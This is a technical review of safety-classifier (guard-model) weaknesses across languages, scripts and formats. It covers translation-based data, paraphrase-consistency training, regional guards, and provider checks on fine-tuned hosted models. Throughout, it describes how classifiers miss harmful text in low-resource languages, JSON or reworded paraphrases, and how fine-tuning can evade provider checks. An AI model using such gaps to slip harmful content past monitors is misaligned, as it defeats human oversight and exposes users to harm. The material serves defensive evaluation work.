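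In an early version, Astroware translated only the harmful prompts. The classifier then flagged harmless sentences in other scripts with near certainty, including the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". A short calculation shows why. For a text *x* in language *L*, the odds that it is unsafe are

$$\frac{P(\text{unsafe}\mid x,L)}{P(\text{safe}\mid x,L)}=\frac{P(\text{unsafe}\mid L)}{P(\text{safe}\mid L)}\times\frac{P(x\mid\text{unsafe},L)}{P(x\mid\text{safe},L)}$$

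The first factor on the right depends only on how many safe and unsafe examples the language has. If every Chinese example is unsafe, that factor is infinite, so the content of the sentence no longer matters. A classifier trained on such data can get every Chinese example right just by recognising the script.

To fix this, Astroware translated each harmful prompt together with its harmless counterpart. The report describes the result as roughly balanced in every language, but its breakdown shows that harmful prompts make up 45% of the English data and only 25% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data. If a classifier learned these proportions exactly, it would give a borderline prompt a 60% chance of being unsafe in English but only 38% in Chinese. The shortcut would be weaker than before and would bias the classifier in the opposite direction, towards missing harm.

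Adding languages can also unbalance the whole dataset. In one uncontrolled build, safe translations grew to about 66% of the data, and the classifier missed more harmful prompts in English. Astroware then capped each non-English language at eight examples per policy subcategory.

The results show that balancing did not solve the problem everywhere:

| Language group | Harmful share of training data | False-positive rate, 0.8B model | False-positive rate, 4B model |
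|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.4% | 22.1% | 16.1% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 25.4% | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| Arabic script | 27.7% | 22.9% | 17.8% |
| European and Semitic | 26.7% | 16.2% | 12.7% |
| Indic | 28.7% | 68.5% | 60.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 30.1% | 62.7% | 52.6% |

An unfamiliar script no longer seems to be enough to trigger a flag, because the rates for Chinese and Arabic script are close to the English one. But the smaller model still blocks about two-thirds of safe prompts in the last two groups. (The report's text compares these rates with an English rate of 4.3%, but that figure comes from other benchmarks.)

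Astroware says this is because these two groups have the smallest share of harmful examples, but the table shows smaller shares in the three groups above them. A smaller share should also make a classifier flag less, not more. The translation model doesn't explain the result either, because the Indic group shared one with Chinese and the Southeast Asian group shared one with the European languages. The cause could be weaker knowledge of these languages in the base model, but the report doesn't test this.

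The results also cover fewer languages than the group names suggest. The smaller model's reported overall false-positive rate is 23.9%, and its F1 is 86.1. Weighting the groups by the 17 languages in PolyGuardPrompts reproduces both numbers exactly, whereas weighting them by the languages in the training data gives a false-positive rate of about 35%. The results therefore probably come from PolyGuardPrompts, where the only Indic language is Hindi and the only Southeast Asian one is Thai, so the last two rows probably describe one language each. The two multilingual tests on which the model scored 86.1 were probably also the same test, though Astroware calls the matching scores reassuring.

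### When translation fails without anyone noticing

Three other faults came from the translation itself:

| Fault | How it showed | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| The translating model refuses, in the target language | A Swahili refusal was in the data under a harmless label | Compare each translation with known refusals and drop close matches |
| The output is stuck in a loop | Over 27% of one provider's Yoruba output was repetition | Drop texts with too few distinct words or a repeated word pair |
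| The checking model rejects good translations | It rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations that a review found accurate | Switch the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba |

The Swahili refusal got through because the filter looked for English phrases. Astroware replaced it with a multilingual embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings are close together, whatever their language. The new filter compares every translation with 16 refusals. Refusals had similarity scores between 0.85 and 0.95, and genuine translations scored between 0.40 and 0.61, so a cut-off of 0.72 separates them well.

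Removing refusals creates a new imbalance between harmful and harmless prompts, because the prompts that models refuse to translate are mostly harmful. Astroware typically lost 5% to 20% of its harmful prompts per language, and more in low-resource languages. A developer can restore the balance by dropping the harmless counterpart of each lost prompt or by sending the lost prompt to a different translation model.

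The repetition filter drops a text if fewer than 40% of its words are distinct or if any two-word sequence occurs four times or more. It does not check texts of fewer than eight words. In a pilot, it produced no false positives on Tamil, Czech or Greek, but it could delete long, normal prompts, since a page of English easily contains "of the" four times.

The Amharic fault is the hardest to fix. For harmful prompts, a second language model normally checks that the translation makes the same request and hasn't become milder. In the Amharic pilot, this check would have removed almost all the good data, so switching it off was reasonable. But the remaining filters detect only refusals and repetition, so a fluent translation that turns a request for a bomb into a question about fireworks would pass both. As a result, the languages with the weakest translation get the least checking. The report's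 pilot was in Amharic, and the report gives no comparable figures for Hausa or Yoruba.

We can't tell whether this did any harm, because the report gives no error rates for African languages, although they make up 8.4% of the training data. The obvious alternative is to pay speakers of each language to read a few hundred translated prompts. They could also estimate how often the checking model is wrong in their language, so that the developer can decide whether to use it there.

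Another option is to label the text again after translation, as *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) did. Relabelling can correct labels when translation has removed the harm, but only if the labelling model understands the language, which was the problem in Amharic.

Astroware also found that translation models turn slang and clipped messages into polite, complete sentences. Users don't write that way, and the classifier could learn to treat polished text as a clue to the label. Astroware therefore required the translating model to name the tone of the original before translating, and to keep that tone.

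The same instructions required Hindi in Devanagari and ruled out romanized Hindi. This makes the translations consistent but leaves out the way many people type Hindi. According to the report, mixed-language text is also only partly covered. BanglaShield's separately trained versions suggest that a classifier needs examples in each script, so a developer whose users romanize their language should add romanized text under both labels.

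### The same rule for JSON, tables and code blocks

A classifier can learn to use a format as a shortcut, just as it did with the Chinese script. If developers collect jailbreaks in JSON but take their safe examples from ordinary chat, the classifier learns to treat curly brackets as a sign of danger.

HaloGuard's data therefore uses the same wrappers for harmful prompts and their harmless counterparts. A program places prompts inside JSON, XML, Markdown, tables or code blocks. It also changes spacing or capitalization, or applies common text encodings. The pool from which Astroware built the training data includes 210,396 prompts changed in these ways. The program changes translated prompts too, using a set of 20 changes that work in any script and 11 that suit only Latin letters. Because a program makes the changes, they take almost no work and can't alter the meaning the way a translation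 can. StepGuard's matched runs apply the same idea to agents' tools.

Wrapping a prompt in another format is a limited way to teach formats. A classifier can handle a sentence in a JSON field by learning to ignore the brackets, but that won't teach it to judge a shell command, or a recipe whose ingredients and amounts are in separate table cells. Learning to judge those requires examples in which the harm depends on the structure, again with safe counterparts. HaloGuard 1.0 has no published error rates by format, so it is unknown how well the wrappers worked even for prose.

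Developers can check for such shortcuts before training by trying to predict each example's label from only its language, script and format. If the predictions are more accurate than always guessing the more common label, the data is unbalanced. Checking combinations also helps, because JSON and Hindi could each be balanced while every Hindi prompt in JSON is harmful.

### Keep all versions of an item together

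Developers hold back part of their data for testing. When the data contains many versions of each prompt, splitting it row by row makes the test too easy. A classifier might be trained on the English version of a prompt and then tested on its Turkish translation, so a good score could just reflect memorized content.

The harmless counterparts make this worse. HaloGuard uses 97.45% of its data for training, and a random split in that proportion would put a given test prompt's counterpart in the training set about 97% of the time. The classifier would then have trained on one half of the pair, with its label, before being tested on whether it can distinguish arson from fire investigation.

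Astroware avoids this by splitting the data by concept. A prompt, its counterpart, and all their translations and wrapped versions go into the same part. A fixed formula assigns each group to a part, so rebuilding the dataset gives the same split. Searching for duplicates afterwards wouldn't work as well, since an English prompt and its Amharic translation have no words in common.

Splitting by concept doesn't make the test fully independent of the training data, because both still come from the same models and the same policy. Scores can drop a lot on data from elsewhere, as they did for the Polish classifier HerBERT. Outside tests also have to be checked for a shared origin with the training data. Astroware says its data shares no English source with PolyGuardPrompts, but the real prompts it used as style models and hard examples include 49,550 from WildGuard, whose test items are the source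 of PolyGuardPrompts. Astroware took only WildGuard's training data, so it didn't copy the test items, but PolyGuardPrompts still isn't an entirely outside test for it.

### Training a guard to score paraphrases alike

All these methods add labelled examples. *Guarding the Meaning*, the study that found large changes in verdict between English paraphrases, also tests a way to reduce these changes without labels. The idea is that a guard should score every version of a text the same, even if the right score is unknown.

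The researchers had a small language model write answers and several paraphrases of each, then discard paraphrases that changed the meaning. The guard scores all versions of an answer, and a formula combines the scores into one target. Training then moves each score towards that target by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|p_i-\hat p|$$

where $p_i$ is the score of version *i*, $\hat p$ is the target and *n* is the number of versions.

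The choice of target matters most. The average is the obvious candidate, but in the experiments it pushed scores towards "safe". A guard that passes everything never changes its verdict, so it looks consistent and is useless. The researchers instead chose the target from the shape of the scores. With scores that run from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe), the rule is:

| Pattern of scores | Target |
|---|---|
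| A few versions look much safer than the rest | 75th percentile |
| A few versions look much less safe than the rest | 25th percentile |
| Roughly symmetrical | 60th percentile |

The study's scores run in the opposite direction, from unsafe to safe, so its percentiles are reversed. The method finds the pattern by converting each score to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and comparing the distances between quartiles.

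Suppose five versions of an answer score 0.05, 0.20, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70. If the training target were the average, 0.44, the guard would learn to pass all five at a threshold of 0.5. But two versions look much safer than the others, so the rule uses the 75th percentile, 0.65, and the guard learns to flag all five.

The researchers trained six guards this way. In the table, the flip rate is the share of answers for which at least one paraphrase changes the verdict, averaged over three bands of scores. Accuracy and calibration come from BeaverTails, a benchmark with human labels:

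| Guard | Flip rate | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 72.5% → 74.5% | 0.256 → 0.183 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 68.7% → 72.0% | 0.283 → 0.185 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 80.8% → 82.9% | 0.087 → 0.127 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 79.9% → 79.8% | 0.047 → 0.089 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 47.7% → 49.1% | 0.483 → 0.444 |
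| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 48.0% → 49.1% | 0.483 → 0.423 |

All six classifiers became more consistent, and five also became slightly more accurate. But ShieldGemma still gets more than half of its verdicts wrong, so making it more consistent has little practical value.

If a guard is well calibrated, about 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 are unsafe, which makes it easier to choose a threshold. Calibration error is the average gap between a guard's confidence and its accuracy. After the training, it fell by 28% to 35% for the two Llama Guard models and by about a tenth for ShieldGemma. For Granite Guardian, which was already well calibrated, it rose by nearly half in the larger model and almost doubled in the smaller one. Rescaling all scores with a constant fitted to labelled data corrected much of the remaining error. This reduced the larger Granite model's error to 0.045, lower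 than before the training, without changing any verdict at a threshold of 0.5.

The gains carried over only partly to new styles, such as legal language and pirate talk. Confident "unsafe" verdicts changed less often in all six guards, so rewording an unsafe answer was less likely to get it through. But confident "safe" verdicts changed more often in three of the six, and each such change is a false alarm. For the larger Granite model, the rate rose from 19% to 27%.

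Some of the training pairs may not have been true paraphrases. On a standard set of human-rated sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs that the filtering model accepted were close in meaning. A stricter setting raised this to 83% but would discard most of the good pairs.

The study used only English paraphrases. The same training could use translations, romanized text or different code formats instead, which could help with languages that have no labelled data. But the rule for choosing the target would need to change. Suppose a guard gives a harmful request a score of 0.90 in English and 0.85 in German, but only 0.30 in Swahili, 0.20 in Amharic and 0.15 in Bangla. Two versions look much less safe than the rest, so the rule picks the 25th percentile, 0.20, and the guard learns to miss the request in English too. With translations, the target should be the English score, or the human label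 if there is one.

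## Covering languages with little training data

No developer can make good training data for every language. Some developers train on a few languages and rely on the base model to generalize to the rest. Others make data for one region.

These approaches address different problems. A classifier with a linguistic gap can't interpret the language, while one with a cultural gap can interpret every word but can't identify what is harmful in that place. For example, a prompt that treats all Indonesians as Muslim can cause offence even in perfect English.

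Translating a prompt into English helps distinguish a gap in language from a gap in local knowledge. If a classifier misses a prompt in Tamil but catches it in English, the problem is the language. If it misses both, it probably lacks local knowledge or follows a different policy.

### CREST: training on 13 languages to cover 100

Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, built an input classifier for 100 languages in five steps:

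1. **Translate.** They machine-translated the harmful prompts of MultiJail into all 100 languages.
2. **Locate each language.** XLM-R, an encoder pretrained on text in these languages, turned every sentence into a list of numbers. Averaging the lists for a language gave it a single position.
3. **Group.** A standard clustering algorithm sorted the positions into eight groups. One contains 16 languages of South Asia, and another contains Swahili, Hausa, Amharic and four more African languages.
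4. **Choose.** They picked one to three languages per group that they considered well resourced: Spanish, English, German, Russian, Czech, Finnish, Hindi, Tamil, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Swahili and Filipino.
5. **Train.** They translated about 30,000 labelled English examples from Aegis into the other 12 languages and fine-tuned XLM-R on the prompts. The larger version has 560 million parameters.

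Bansal and Mishra's stated reason for using eight groups of languages can't be right. They say eight maximised inertia, the total squared distance between each language and the centre of its group, but inertia is highest with only one group.

They tested the classifier on six English benchmarks and on machine translations of them into 11 low-resource languages it had not trained on. Four of the benchmarks contain only unsafe prompts, so a classifier that flags everything scores 100 on them. Separating these from the other two changes the picture (F1, larger version):

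| Benchmarks | English | Average of 11 untrained languages |
|---|---|---|
| Four with only unsafe prompts | 88.7 | 88.4 |
| Two with safe and unsafe prompts | 81.7 | 77.5 |
| All six | 86.3 | 84.8 |

The overall loss is 1.6 points, but it is about 4 points on the benchmarks that penalise false alarms. The Thai results probably show why. The classifier seems to flag Thai text more readily than English, whether or not it is harmful. On one of the unsafe-only sets, it caught 79% of prompts in Thai and 71% in English. On a set that also has harmless requests, its F1 fell from 78 in English to 69 in Thai. The Thai score is close to the 67 it would get by flagging everything if half the requests are harmful.

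The classifier transfers better to well-resourced languages related to those it was trained on. It scored between 85.3 and 86.1 in French, Italian and Portuguese, which were not in its training data, and about the same in German and Spanish, which were.

### Which languages to train on

Bansal and Mishra also trained versions on one Indian language each and tested every version on 15 Indian languages. The Hindi version averaged 85.6, the Kannada version 84.8 and the Sindhi version 78.0. Hindi has the most text of the three, so XLM-R probably represents it best.

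Training on the target language instead of Hindi hardly helped. In Assamese, a version trained on Assamese scored 0.7 points higher than the Hindi version, but in Sindhi, the Hindi version scored 0.5 points higher than the one trained on Sindhi. Both the training and test data were machine translations, so text written by Sindhi speakers might help more.

Another experiment compared training on Hindi, Chinese or both, with tests in six languages from each group:

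| Trained on | Indian languages, unsafe-only sets | Indian languages, mixed sets | East and Southeast Asian languages, unsafe-only sets | East and Southeast Asian languages, mixed sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 91.0 | 76.8 | 88.4 | 78.3 |
| Chinese | 86.2 | 75.7 | 89.2 | 79.2 |
| Both | 93.8 | 75.3 | 92.5 | 77.0 |

Training on a language from the same group gives slightly better results in every column, which supports choosing by group. Bansal and Mishra also conclude that combining Hindi and Chinese helps, but the combination raised scores only on the sets without safe prompts. On the mixed sets, it did worse than either language alone, so the extra language may just have made the classifier flag more prompts.

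None of these experiments compares the 13 chosen languages with 13 others, such as the most widely spoken ones, so the grouping may matter less than training on many languages.

### What CREST's translated tests leave out

All the low-resource scores come from machine-translated English prompts, so they measure only the linguistic gap. They also leave out long messages, because the researchers removed texts of more than 512 tokens. This most affected languages whose text the tokenizer splits into many tokens.

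Two other datasets are closer to local content. On IndicSafe, a South Asian safety benchmark, the larger version scored 81.8 in the original languages and 84.9 in English translation. This gap of about 3 points is similar to the loss on the mixed sets.

On Cultural Kaleidoscope, whose questions all concern culturally specific harms, the larger version caught only about 40%. WalledGuard, an English-only guard, caught 51%, so the language of the questions is very unlikely to have been the obstacle. A gap in cultural knowledge explains the result better than the limits of machine translation, which is the explanation Bansal and Mishra give.

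### SEA-Guard: generating data for a region

In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) tried to cover local harms in seven Southeast Asian countries. They generated prompts in English and seven regional languages, including Thai, Tamil and Burmese.

Each prompt starts as a specification with a country, a type of request, an intended label and one of 53 topics, such as food prohibitions or territorial disputes. A language model expands this into detailed guidelines, and a second model uses them to write the prompt in English and the local language. The detailed guidelines make the second model less likely to refuse. It writes in the voice of one of six personas, such as a foreign visitor or a local child. Four models then write answers.

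To label a prompt, a model rates it ten times, each time reasoning from scratch and choosing one of five levels from safe (0) to harmful (1). The prompt is labelled safe if the average is below 0.33, harmful if it is above 0.66, and "sensitive" otherwise. For example, if six runs give 0.75 and four give 0.5, the average is 0.65 and the label is "sensitive", although a single run would probably have labelled the prompt harmful.

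The researchers dropped prompts whose label differed from the intended one or whose content didn't fit the country. They also removed examples that a simple word-based classifier could label with confidence. Many safe prompts were questions and many harmful ones were commands, so a guard could have learned to detect the phrasing instead of the harm. About 870,000 samples per language remained after this filtering.

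Thirty-two native speakers checked 100 samples each. They rated 8% as poor in both writing and labels, mostly in Burmese, where the text sometimes switched into Thai or English. Only two people checked the Thai samples, so the estimates for individual languages are rough.

### Did regional data close the cultural gap?

The same five researchers built the main test, *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025). Native speakers approved its 13,830 prompts and 7,810 answers. The cultural prompts come in two sets. People wrote the "in the wild" prompts in the regional languages. The "content generation" prompts, which annotators translated from English, ask for things like social-media posts.

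The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision across all thresholds. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one scores the share of harmful items. Scores on the two sets are therefore not comparable with each other, but a guard's scores in English and the regional languages are:

| Guard | In the wild, English | In the wild, regional | Content generation, English | Content generation, regional |
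|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 97.4 | 95.6 | 55.4 | 44.1 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 8B | 98.6 | 94.9 | 53.8 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 98.7 | 98.0 | 54.2 | 47.6 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 98.0 | 96.0 | 58.7 | 59.4 |
| SEA-Guard 12B | 99.5 | 99.0 | 59.7 | 61.7 |

On the content-generation prompts, SEA-Guard beats Qwen3Guard by 5.5 points in English and 14.1 in the regional languages. Better Thai or Burmese can't explain the English gain, so cultural knowledge accounts for at most 5.5 points of the regional gain, and language ability accounts for the other 8.6. Even the English gain may partly reflect that the same team defined harm for both SEA-Guard and the test. ShieldGemma, which is larger but had no special regional training, comes within 1 point of SEA-Guard in English and 2.3 in the regional languages.

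The labelling method limits how much the guard can learn about culture. With ten runs per prompt, the method scored only 68.2 in English and 65.4 in the regional languages on these prompts, so more data labelled this way would contain the same mistakes.

SEA-Guard's default threshold is also too low for this kind of content. At that threshold, SEA-Guard flagged 56% of the safe content-generation prompts in English and 49% in the regional languages. Its F1 in the regional languages was 46.5, about the same as Llama Guard 3's 46.6, but Llama Guard flagged only 16% of the safe prompts. If the test counts "sensitive" prompts as safe, they could account for some of SEA-Guard's false alarms.

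The guard did much better on the in-the-wild prompts. In the regional languages, it flagged 0.8% of safe prompts and reached an F1 of 91.0, compared with 1.6% and 85.3 for Qwen3Guard. The F1 gain was almost the same in English, so it probably comes from better coverage of the harms rather than better language skills.

### IndicGuard: cultural data without a visible gain

*IndicGuard* covers English and ten Indian languages with a 4-billion-parameter model. Its developers trained one version on data about generic harms and another on the same data plus the culture-specific rows translated from Hindi. The second version scored slightly lower in all 11 languages. Average F1 fell from 85.8 to 85.4 on prompts and from 84.4 to 83.2 on answers.

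The two versions may not have been tested on the same items, so the cultural rows may have done no harm, but there is no sign that they helped. The paper concludes that each kind of data improves the guard, but its summary of the gains compares one finished model's scores on different test sets, which can't show the effect of training data.

IndicGuard beats the earlier CultureGuard model by 5.0 points on generic prompts and 3.3 points on culture-specific ones, so its lead doesn't come mainly from handling cultural content. The test data comes from IndicGuard's own project.

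The results on six languages left out of training are more informative:

| Language | F1 on prompts |
|---|---|
| Nepali | 83.9 |
| Assamese | 82.9 |
| Maithili | 80.6 |
| Sanskrit | 79.1 |
| Dogri | 76.9 |
| Konkani | 75.3 |
| Average of the trained languages | 88.0 |

The loss ranges from 4 to 13 points, a wider range than the 4% to 8% given in the paper. It averages 9 points on generic prompts and 7 on culture-specific ones, which suggests that the gap is linguistic. All six languages are normally written in scripts that the training data covers, so the loss could be larger for a language whose script it doesn't cover.

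The developers also report that the guard never flagged a safe prompt on XSTest, a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound dangerous and harmful ones for contrast. But it was right on 58.57% of the unsafe prompts and 58.67% overall, which is possible only if about one prompt in 400 counted as safe. The perfect result therefore probably rests on a single prompt. BanglaShield's test is better evidence, even though it includes many product complaints. In that test, the guard wrongly flagged 11% of safe prompts in Bangla script.

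### LionGuard 2: a small classifier for Singapore

*LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) uses separate components for language and local harm. An OpenAI embedding model turns each text into 3,072 numbers, and a classifier with 0.85 million parameters learns from those numbers what counts as harmful in Singapore. The embedding model stays fixed, so training takes about a minute on an ordinary processor.

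The training data has just 26,207 texts: 20,333 comments from local forums, 2,098 comments rewritten as chatbot requests and 3,776 texts from public English collections. Three language models, chosen in the same way as those for RabakBench, labelled everything, and the researchers kept only texts on which all three agreed. About 13% of the texts, roughly 3,400, are unsafe.

Local data improved the classifier far more than public English data did. Its average F1 across benchmarks was 80.3 when trained only on Singaporean comments, 45.3 when trained only on public English data, and 81.5 when trained on both. But the comments contain both Singlish and local harms, so this comparison can't separate the effect of covering the language from the effect of covering the harms.

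The training data has no Chinese, Malay or Tamil except for words mixed into Singlish, so the scores in those languages show more clearly what the embedding model contributes. On RabakBench, the classifier scored 88.1 in Singlish, 87.8 and 78.4 in Chinese and Malay (two tables differ on which score belongs to which language), and 66.6 in Tamil. The embeddings evidently transfer local definitions of harm to some languages better than others.

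These scores are less impressive than they look, because flagging every item in RabakBench would score about 87. The commercial services and Llama Guard models in the comparison all scored 74 or less, but LionGuard 2 may have scored higher just because it flags more. LionGuard 2 and RabakBench also come from the same researchers and draw on similar comments.

Native speakers wrote a further 391 test cases, many of them deliberately tricky:

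| Language | LionGuard 2, accuracy | Accuracy from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 85.5% | 83.8% |
| Malay | 79.5% | 83.7% |
| Tamil | 40.7% | 66.7% |

An outside test by Tasawong and colleagues found mixed results for LionGuard 2. It had an F1 of 88.6 on in-the-wild English prompts about Singapore, slightly above Qwen3Guard's 86.5, though it flagged 4.8% of safe prompts and Qwen3Guard flagged none. Its F1 was only 44.4 on the regional-language version of these prompts, evidently in Tamil. On English content-generation prompts about Singapore, its AUPRC was 32.1, far below Qwen3Guard's 52.7. Training on local forum posts apparently helped it detect the abuse found there, but not local sensitivities in general.

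Machine-translated training data made the Tamil problem worse. A version trained on Singlish alone scored 50.9 on RabakBench's Tamil items, but adding Malay and Tamil translations of the same comments reduced this to 23.1. Tan and colleagues suspect that the translating model lost much of the toxicity. Translated training data seemed to work for CREST, but CREST's test prompts were also machine-translated, without the care taken in RabakBench to keep the original harshness.

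The choice of embedding model mattered even more. Replacing OpenAI's model with any of five alternatives lowered the Singlish score from 88.1 to between 45 and 64. Some alternatives placed English sentences closer to their Malay and Tamil translations than OpenAI's model did, yet produced worse classifiers. Developers therefore have to train and test a classifier on each candidate model instead of choosing the one that best aligns languages.

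### Choosing an approach

Before collecting training data, a developer should translate the classifier's misses into English, have a speaker of the original language check the translations, and run the classifier on them. If it now catches most of them, the gap is linguistic; otherwise, training it on more languages won't help.

| Approach | Languages | Budget | Native speakers | Harms it suits |
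|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer, as in CREST | Dozens or more | Machine translation and one GPU | A few per language, for testing | The same everywhere, such as bomb-making |
| Generated regional data, as in SEA-Guard | Several in one region | Millions of samples, with about 40 model runs to label and check each prompt | Several per language, to check labels and write tests | Local subjects that the labelling model already understands |
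| Small classifier on embeddings, as in LionGuard 2 | Those the embedding model handles well | An ordinary processor and a fee for embeddings | Enough to guide the labelling and write tests | Abuse that appears in existing local text |
| A guard that reads a policy, as tested in UbuntuGuard | Those the guard reads well | No training, but often a larger model | Local experts to write the rules | Anything a written rule can define |

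Cross-lingual transfer is the sensible default for detecting universal harms in many languages. The training languages should include a well-resourced relative of each target language. The test set should include safe prompts in every target language, because CREST's losses are in false alarms.

For local harms, the choice of method depends mainly on what local people can provide. A small classifier suits cases where they can supply a collection of real posts, while a few experts with little time may achieve more by writing rules than by labelling examples. Generating regional data makes sense when several languages share a budget, but native speakers should first label a few hundred prompts to check how accurately the labelling model handles content from the region.

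If no native speakers are available, transfer is the only practical option of the four. The developer can then test for universal harms with translated prompts, but shouldn't claim that the classifier covers local harms.

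## Running the classifier on a service that hosts tuned models

When a customer tunes a hosted model, the provider's classifier stays the same, but the model may start to answer in a language or format on which the provider never tested the classifier. The classifier's measured error rates then no longer apply to that customer's traffic.

Customers often tune models to handle a new language or format. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* recommends the method for translation and for producing content in a specific format, and says it can also improve how a model writes JSON and tool calls. Tuning takes little data. OpenAI accepts as few as 10 examples and sees improvements with 50 to 100. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that customers can also use tuning to get harmful answers past a provider's checks.

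### The checks that providers describe

A provider can check the training data, the tuned model and the live traffic. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the first two checks for GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Before training, Microsoft screens the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and the training job fails if any of this content is above a set severity. After training, Microsoft simulates a conversation with the tuned model and refuses to deploy the model if too many answers are harmful. Customers can't change the thresholds for either check.

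OpenAI tests each tuned model in 13 categories, such as illicit advice and threatening harassment, and blocks the model if too many answers fail in any category. It also seems to screen training files. In the OpenAI forum thread *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer reports that OpenAI rejected a file even though its public moderation tool had flagged almost nothing in it. If that is typical, customers can't reliably check their own data in advance.

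Microsoft offers filters that screen live requests and answers separately from the model. AWS says its model-hosting service, Bedrock, may run automated abuse detection, and it advises customers to watch for shifts in how people use their application. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says the company may block individual users over suspicious activity in biology or chemistry.

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, new customers lost access in May 2026, and existing ones can start training jobs only until 6 January 2027. But tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models, so they will need a working classifier well after the last training job.

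Neither Microsoft's nor OpenAI's page on fine-tuning mentions the language or format of the answers the company tests. This omission matters if another model labels the answers. Microsoft's *Safety evaluations transparency note* describes such a set-up for testing applications, in which one GPT-4o model makes the attacks and another labels the answers.

Suppose that 10% of a tuned model's answers in such a test are harmful and the limit is 5% (both numbers are invented). If the labelling model catches 90% of the harmful answers and raises no false alarms, it measures 9%, and the tuned model fails. If the answers are in Swahili and the labelling model catches only 40% of the harmful ones, it measures 4%, and the tuned model passes. The check before deployment can therefore miss the same harmful text as the live classifier.

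### Profiling the tuned model's answers

A provider can reduce this risk by finding out which languages and formats the tuned model produces and testing the classifier on them. Only parts of this procedure are documented practice, and the rest is an inference from evidence that language and format affect classifier verdicts.

1. **Sample the answers.** Send the tuned model requests like the customer's own, plus a fixed set of unsafe requests. The unsafe ones are necessary because the model may refuse in English prose but comply in JSON. A random sample of 300 answers has a 95% chance of including any form that makes up at least 1% of the total. *Basis: Microsoft and OpenAI both document testing a tuned model's answers for harm, though not for form.*
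2. **Record each answer's language, script and format.** A program can recognise JSON, code and most scripts. Romanized and code-mixed answers may need a person who reads the language. Swahili inside JSON counts as a separate form, because good results on Swahili prose and on English JSON don't guarantee a good result on the combination. *Basis: inference.*
3. **Run paired tests in the forms that occur.** All customers share the classifier, so the provider can test each form once and reuse the result. This takes a library of safe and unsafe answers with trusted labels, written in English prose and in each common form. *Basis: inference, although LinguaGuardBench and ToolRosetta used the same method on agent guards.*
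4. **Serve, restrict or review.** Serve the model if recall and the false-positive rate are acceptable in every common form. If one form fails, the provider can block that form or convert it into one that passed, as ToolRosetta's parser did with shell commands. If neither is possible, a person has to review answers in that form before users see them. *Basis: Microsoft and OpenAI document blocking a harmful model. Restricting a model because the classifier can't read its answers is an inference.*

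The results also give an estimate of the classifier's overall recall for one customer. If $w_f$ is the share of the model's unsafe answers that come in form *f*, and $r_f$ is the classifier's recall on that form, then

$$\text{overall recall}=\sum_f w_f\,r_f$$

Suppose a classifier's recall is 90% on English prose, 60% on Swahili prose and 50% on English JSON. If 10%, 20% and 70% of a tuned model's unsafe answers come in these forms, respectively, overall recall is 56%. The provider has to measure these shares on unsafe answers, since a model can use different forms for safe and unsafe ones. The provider should also set a minimum recall for each form, because someone who discovers the form with the lowest recall can ask for it every time.

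A profile goes out of date when the customer tunes the model again. A new instruction such as "reply only in JSON" can have much the same effect. The provider therefore needs to keep counting how many answers in live traffic take each form, and what share of them are flagged. These counts contain no customer text, so they should be acceptable even on a service that promises to store very little. Microsoft, for example, keeps only the final verdict from its evaluations.

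### Why the output classifier has to read the answer

Tuning changes a model's answers, so a classifier that reads only the input can't detect its effects. If the base model refuses to explain how to make a poison and the tuned model explains it, the classifier receives the same request both times.

An output classifier can have the same weakness if it relies mostly on the request. A paired test won't reveal this, because when a tester translates only the answers, a classifier that ignores them has a flip rate of zero and looks robust.

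*HaloGuard 2.0* describes an output guard that, like the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, scores an answer token by token as the main model writes it. Astroware trained the guard's first version on 478,532 English answers, and 97.8% of the unsafe ones were harmful from the first token. The guard rarely saw an answer begin safely and then turn harmful, so it could do well by judging the request rather than the answer.

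Astroware tested this with 332 requests, each with one safe answer and one that became harmful partway through:

| What the first version flagged | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the unsafe answer (correct) | 13.9% |
| Both answers | 45.8% |
| Neither answer | 40.4% |
| Only the safe answer | 0% |

The evidence suggests that this guard relied mainly on the request. It gave both answers the same verdict in 86% of pairs, and its first flag on an unsafe answer typically came 40 tokens before the harmful part began. It must have used the answers a little, because a guard that ignored them would never tell the two apart, and this one's verdicts differed on 46 pairs and were right on all of them. Astroware argues that the zero in the last row shows that the guard didn't read the answers, since a guard that read them would sometimes flag only the safe one. But a perfect guard would also have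 a zero there.

Two early attempts to fix the problem failed. Astroware first relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding matching unsafe answers. This halved the false-positive rate but lowered recall by 17 points, apparently because the guard learned that whole topics were safe. Astroware then added matched answers but used different models to write the safe and unsafe ones. The guard got 88% of the test pairs right, but its average F1 on six English benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. It may have learned to recognise each model's writing style, which would help on test pairs made the same way but hardly anywhere else.

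For the final correction, the same model wrote the safe and unsafe answers to each request, with similar vocabulary and length. About half of the unsafe answers began with harmless text, such as a refusal or a general overview. Astroware trained a copy of the guard on 106,043 of these answers, then averaged the copy's weights with the original's. F1 on the six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false positives fell from 1,465 to 912.

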